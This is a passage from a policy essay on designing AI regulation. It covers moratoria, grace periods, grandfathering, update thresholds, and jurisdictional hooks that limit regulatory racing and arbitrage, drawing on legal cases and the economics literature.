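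The decision does not protect every moratorium, because courts must consider the circumstances, including the length of the pause. The trial court had found 32 months reasonable for this plan. In his dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist put the pause at nearly six years, because a court order kept owners from building after the agency's moratorium ended. The Institute for Justice (2002), a law firm that defends property rights, objected that governments could now use procedural delays to stop people from building homes. A fixed end date reduces that danger. Tahoe's 1987 plan also reduced the loss to owners who could not build by letting them sell development rights for use elsewhere in the basin.

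A similar pause on new AI releases would prevent launches timed to get ahead of the rules, but it would also delay every product that would have launched anyway. That delay is hard to justify unless an early launch could do irreversible harm, as when a developer releases a dangerous model's files for anyone to download.

### Applications filed before a vote

A city that schedules a vote on a moratorium gives developers a reason to apply before the vote, as Microsoft may have done in Aurora. Some US courts address this with the pending-ordinance doctrine, which lets a city refuse or delay a permit if the developer applied after the city publicly declared that it intended to change its zoning. According to the Florida Senate's *Pending Ordinance Doctrine* (2010), the aim is to prevent a "race of diligence", in which developers try to get permits before the city finishes its ordinance.

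The doctrine needs a test for when a change is pending, because otherwise a city could claim to have been considering almost any change. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), a Florida appeals court required active, documented work that would normally lead to the change. The city council or planning board must at least know about the work, and an employee's remark that a change would be desirable is not enough.

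Florida courts also protect some owners who relied on the old rule. In one case, the town of Largo rezoned land for apartments knowing that a buyer was relying on the change. After the buyer spent $379,000, the court would not let the town reverse the zoning. A city may also lose in court if it changes its law in bad faith to block one applicant. These limits protect honest developers, but they make the outcome harder to predict.

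State legislatures can override the doctrine with vested-rights statutes, which bring back the race it is meant to stop. The law firm Babst Calland describes a Pennsylvania township that first advertised a zoning change in December 2019 and held a hearing on 14 January 2020, the same day the developer Jaindl applied to build a warehouse. The township adopted the change two weeks later and applied it to the warehouse. An appeals court reversed that decision, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild, because a state statute protects preliminary development plans from ordinances enacted after the plans are filed.

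### Exemptions that expire

A grace period reduces the reward for launching early by limiting how long the exemption lasts. Some US cities set grace periods when they change their zoning. Los Angeles gave businesses in newly residential areas five years to close or move, and in 1954 a California court upheld the deadline against the owner of a plumbing business. The EU's MiCA regulation gave crypto companies a grace period, and Article 111 of the AI Act gives one to existing general-purpose models.

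Delaying a rule keeps harmful products on the market longer. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, argues that it is often better to apply part of a rule to everyone immediately than to delay all of it, because the least useful parts may add very little. If the net benefit of each further part falls steadily to zero, dropping the final 10% of the rule loses only 1% of the total net benefit, while a delay that gives companies the same relief loses about 10%. An AI law could, for example, require incident reports immediately and allow more time for expensive audits.

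Kaplow also warns about delays that cover new products as well as old ones. Companies may then hurry to launch during the delay, especially if the rule will permanently exempt whatever they launch in time. The AI Act's high-risk rules have both features.

### Duties on continued operation

Legislators can attach a duty to operating or selling a product, so that it applies to old and new products from the same day. Texas did this with driverless cars, so Tesla needed authorisation in May 2026 even though it had launched the year before.

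*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2007) offers a way to decide which duties should work like this. It distinguishes durable precautions, such as a filter on a factory chimney, from ones a company must keep repeating, such as checking a tank for leaks. Inspecting a tank three times a week costs the same this year no matter how often the company inspected it last year. An old factory therefore has no good claim to an exemption from inspections, though it may have a good claim to keep its existing filter.

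For an AI company, monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents are like the inspections. Changing the training data is more like replacing the filter, because an existing model may need expensive retraining. A law could require monitoring and reporting for every model immediately, and give companies more time to bring existing models into line with rules on how models are built.

The main drawback of continued duties is that a company may withdraw an old product instead of paying to change it, leaving customers such as hospitals without software they rely on. They are also of little use for models that anyone can download.

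### When an update becomes a new product

Any exemption for existing products needs a rule about updates. Shavell criticises American air pollution law for letting owners significantly modify old, dirty power plants and still keep their exemption. The law does set some limits, such as a rule that a rebuilt plant can count as new once the replacement parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new plant. But in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to treat many replacements costing up to 20% of a unit's value as routine maintenance, which could have let owners rebuild a plant in stages. A federal court struck down the 2003 rule in 2006.

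A workable test for software would measure the total change since the cut-off date, so that a company could not divide a new product into small updates. It might have four parts:

- The company registers the exact version it wants to exempt and keeps a copy for testing.
- The exemption ends if the company sells the product for a new purpose.
- It also ends if further training has used more than a set share of the original computing power, or if results on a fixed set of tests have changed by more than a set amount.
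- Security repairs do not count towards these limits.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the same limit applied to the total computation used for retraining, an exempt hiring system whose maker used 5% of the original computation to retrain it each year would lose its exemption in the seventh year. If the maker installed a newer model, the change in test results would probably end the exemption immediately.

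Companies could still stop just below a limit or put off an improvement that would make the product safer. An end date for the exemption reduces both problems because companies then gain less by keeping the old version.

### The same developer under four clauses

The developer from the opening example can spend $4 million to launch earlier. It sees a 60% chance that the rule will be adopted and exempt early launches, which would save it $10 million. To isolate the effect of the clauses, this comparison assumes the 60% stays the same and the $10 million is the cost of complying for five years, at $2 million a year.

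| Clause | Assumed saving (S) | Expected saving (p × S) | Result after spending $4 million to rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | $10 million | $6 million | Gain of $2 million |
| Two-year grace period | $4 million | $2.4 million | Loss of $1.6 million |
| Cut-off at announcement | $0 | $0 | Loss of $4 million |
| Duty on continued operation | $0 | $0 | Loss of $4 million |

Racing stops paying when the saving falls below about $6.7 million ($4 million divided by 0.6), so the developer would race for a four-year grace period but not a three-year one.

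If compliance requires a single $10 million assessment, a two-year grace period saves the developer only about $0.9 million at 5% interest. But if the developer plans to retire the product within those two years, it never has to pay for the assessment, so the grace period is worth as much as a permanent exemption. Grace periods should therefore be short for short-lived products.

The developer must also believe that the grace period will end. If it sees a 50% chance that legislators will make the exemption permanent, the average saving rises to $7 million and the expected saving to $4.2 million, so racing is profitable again. The EU's late postponement of its high-risk rules gave companies some reason to expect such changes, though ESMA's refusal to extend MiCA's final deadline was evidence against them.

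The figure of zero for a cut-off at announcement applies only after the announcement. Before then, the developer would still race if it saw more than a 40% chance of a rule that exempted existing products. Under a duty on continued operation, racing could cost it more than $4 million. If it had to spend $15 million rebuilding its product, as in the earlier example, an 80% chance of the rule would add $12 million to the expected cost of racing.

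### The case for grandfathering

Those figures leave out companies that were not racing. Shavell imagines a factory that installed a legally required smoke filter five years ago, before a better and cheaper one became available. Suppose the old filter prevents $6 million of harm, and the new one would prevent $7 million and cost $3 million. A new factory should install the new filter. Replacing the old factory's filter would also cost $3 million but prevent only $1 million of additional harm, so the public is better off if that factory keeps the filter it has.

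Supporters of grandfathering also argue that it is unfair to apply new rules to companies that relied on the old ones. A company that built something legally may have borrowed money and hired people expecting to keep using it. In a 1994 case that Shavell cites, the US Supreme Court said that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted".

The law also limits retroactive rules. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and courts usually will not apply a civil law to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. EU courts protect legitimate expectations. These limits would make it difficult to punish a developer for a launch that was legal at the time, but they are a much weaker objection to regulating what the developer does with the same model later.

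### Kaplow's argument against relief

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) compares changes in the law to other business risks. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains because they do not bear the full loss. Similarly, companies that expect an exemption from new laws invest too much in products that may turn out to be harmful.

Suppose a developer can save $3 million by choosing a cheaper design over a safer one, but there is a 50% chance that a later rule will force it to spend $10 million on a rebuild. Without an exemption, the cheaper design costs $2 million more on average, so the developer chooses the safer one. If it expects an exemption, it chooses the cheaper design, and other people bear the risk.

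In his 2003 article, Kaplow also calls the reliance argument circular, because people can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one. He argues that large companies can cope with the risk because their many shareholders each bear a small part of it, and that smaller ones can sometimes buy insurance. He would apply some rules retroactively. If a product was always dangerous, making its seller pay for past harm gives other sellers a reason to look for dangers before a regulator does. He makes an exception for products that become harmful only because circumstances change.

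### Replies to Kaplow

Kaplow's argument assumes that the new rule is good. If legislators are likely to ban something harmless, an exemption protects useful investment. Kaplow accepts this, but thinks that if governments are right more often than wrong, his conclusion still holds on average, though less strongly.

Shavell objects that the argument works only where companies pay for the harm they cause, as they do under strict liability or a tax on pollution. Such a company replaces its filter only if the new one costs less than the harm it would prevent. But a regulation that requires the new filter can force the company to spend $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

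Exemptions may also make good rules easier to pass. Matthew Adler notes in *Legal Transitions* that a policy of no relief could delay desirable rules, presumably because existing companies would fight them harder. He adds that some rules work like contracts. If a government promises ten years of tax relief to attract a factory, then withdraws it after two, it will have more trouble attracting investors next time. He also doubts that the effects can always be weighed against each other. Retroactive rules mean unexpected fines for some people but fewer injuries for others, and he does not know whether one outcome is better overall.

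A good reason to set the exemption cut-off at the announcement date is that it roughly separates companies that could not have known what was coming from those that knew and built anyway. Shavell's case for an exemption is strongest for the first group, and Kaplow's case against it is strongest for the second. Even companies that built before the announcement need an exemption only from changes that would cost more than they are worth.

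Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observe that scholars had rarely asked who should decide when to grant relief. One reason not to decide case by case, according to Kaplow, is that it encourages companies to spend money lobbying for special treatment. If a legislature adopted a standard policy on exemptions before any particular industry wanted an exemption, companies would have less to lobby for.

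### Rules that arrive without warning

A government could also prevent racing by keeping a rule secret until it takes effect, but companies and critics could not then find mistakes in the draft, and companies would have no time to comply. Repeated surprises would make investment riskier and, like the export-control order against Anthropic, give developers a reason to leave.

A government can consult openly without encouraging a race to launch if it publishes the draft, sets the cut-off date for exemptions at publication and leaves several months before the duties begin. Companies then have time to prepare, but launching during that time does not earn them an exemption.

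### Choosing a hook that is hard to escape

A rule does not reward relocation if escaping it costs a developer more than complying, and that depends on which connection to the jurisdiction triggers the rule. Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million, and its local customers bring in $50 million of profit. Moving its headquarters would cost $5 million, and training its models abroad would cost an extra $1 million. If the rule applied to developers headquartered in the jurisdiction, the developer would save $5 million by moving. If it applied to models trained there, the developer would save $9 million by training abroad. If it applied to any developer with customers there, the developer would comply, because leaving the market would cost five times as much.

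| Hook | How a developer can escape | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Move its registered office or management | Foreign competitors can sell locally without complying |
| Training site | Rent computers elsewhere | Models trained elsewhere can still enter the market |
| Customers | Withdraw the product | Misses models that a developer uses only internally |
| Company size | Stay below the threshold | Misses small companies with powerful models |

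A size threshold protects small companies from costs they cannot afford, but it can discourage growth. France imposes extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and an unusual number of French companies stop growing at 49.

Legislators can close some of the gaps by writing rules that apply on more than one ground. The EU's privacy law covers companies established in the Union and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. A rule for frontier developers could similarly cover anyone who sells to local customers and anyone who trains or uses a powerful model locally, whatever their revenue. To escape that rule completely, a developer would have to give up its local customers and move its research elsewhere.

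### Accepting another place's approval

A customer-based rule can require a company to get separate approval in every market. Governments can avoid this through mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's approvals. For example, Germany kept out crème de cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less alcohol than German law required. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany generally had to admit drinks that were legal in France, unless it had a strong reason not to, such as protecting health.

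When states accept each other's approvals without agreeing on a minimum standard, they invite jurisdiction shopping, as rate exporting by US banks did. If approval costs $10 million in a strict state and $3 million in a lenient one, a company that spends $5 million to move comes out $2 million ahead. If both states agree on a minimum standard that costs $6 million to meet, moving saves at most $4 million, so the company stays. The minimum has to cover enforcement too, because a regulator can still attract companies by checking less carefully.

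Central supervision, which the European Commission has proposed for crypto companies, deals with that problem. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the eurozone's most significant banks, generally including those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities still supervise most smaller banks, so a central regulator does not have to supervise every company. But a central regulator's mistakes affect the whole market, and companies have more to gain by influencing it.

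National regulators are also vulnerable to influence. In a summary of their research on competition between AI regulators, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of EU law. The summary gives no evidence for this strong accusation. But because Ireland leads many cases against technology companies based there, a weak regulator in Dublin would affect users throughout the EU.

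### When countries can keep different rules

Lancieri and colleagues argue that different national rules can work well when compliance is fairly cheap and economies of scale are not significant. Countries then accept some arbitrage in exchange for making their own choices.

By this test, countries could easily have different rules about telling users they are talking to a machine, because a company can change the notice for each country. Companies would find it much harder to follow different rules about training. If two countries required incompatible training data, a developer might have to train two models at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or leave one market.

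The test should probably also account for who gets hurt. A lenient country that allows an unreliable homework assistant mostly harms its own students, but if it allows a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, the victims may live anywhere. Differences between countries' rules are harder to tolerate when the harm can cross borders, even if every developer could comply cheaply.

Governments can reduce the differences between their rules through harmonisation, which means agreeing on common or compatible ones. Lancieri and colleagues point to merger control, where international bodies helped bring national review rules closer because one country's veto could stop a very large deal. They expect harmonisation to be harder for AI because governments see it as a matter of security and industrial policy. Lancieri's longer article suggests that agreement is more likely within clubs of countries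 with similar interests. A club could recognise its members' safety tests and apply its own tests to products from outside, but a developer that did not need the club's customers could stay out.

Harmonisation can also lead to weak rules. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same permissive approach. That would end jurisdiction shopping, because companies would have no stricter rules to escape.

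### Reaching too far abroad

A country that cannot get others to agree may extend its own law to foreign companies. This is easy to justify when a company deliberately sells to the country's residents, but harder when its only connection to the country is a website that residents can open, since almost every online business would then have to follow almost every country's law.

Small foreign companies may respond by blocking users. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Few of those readers brought the newspapers much business, so the publishers lost little by blocking them. Two countries can also impose conflicting duties. For instance, one might require a developer to hand over safety records that the other forbids it to send abroad.

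A narrower rule could cover companies that advertise in the country, charge in its currency or knowingly serve many of its residents. MiCA similarly makes an exception for customers who approach a foreign exchange themselves. Some companies will exploit such an exception by pretending not to seek customers, so regulators need to examine a company's conduct as well as its terms of use.
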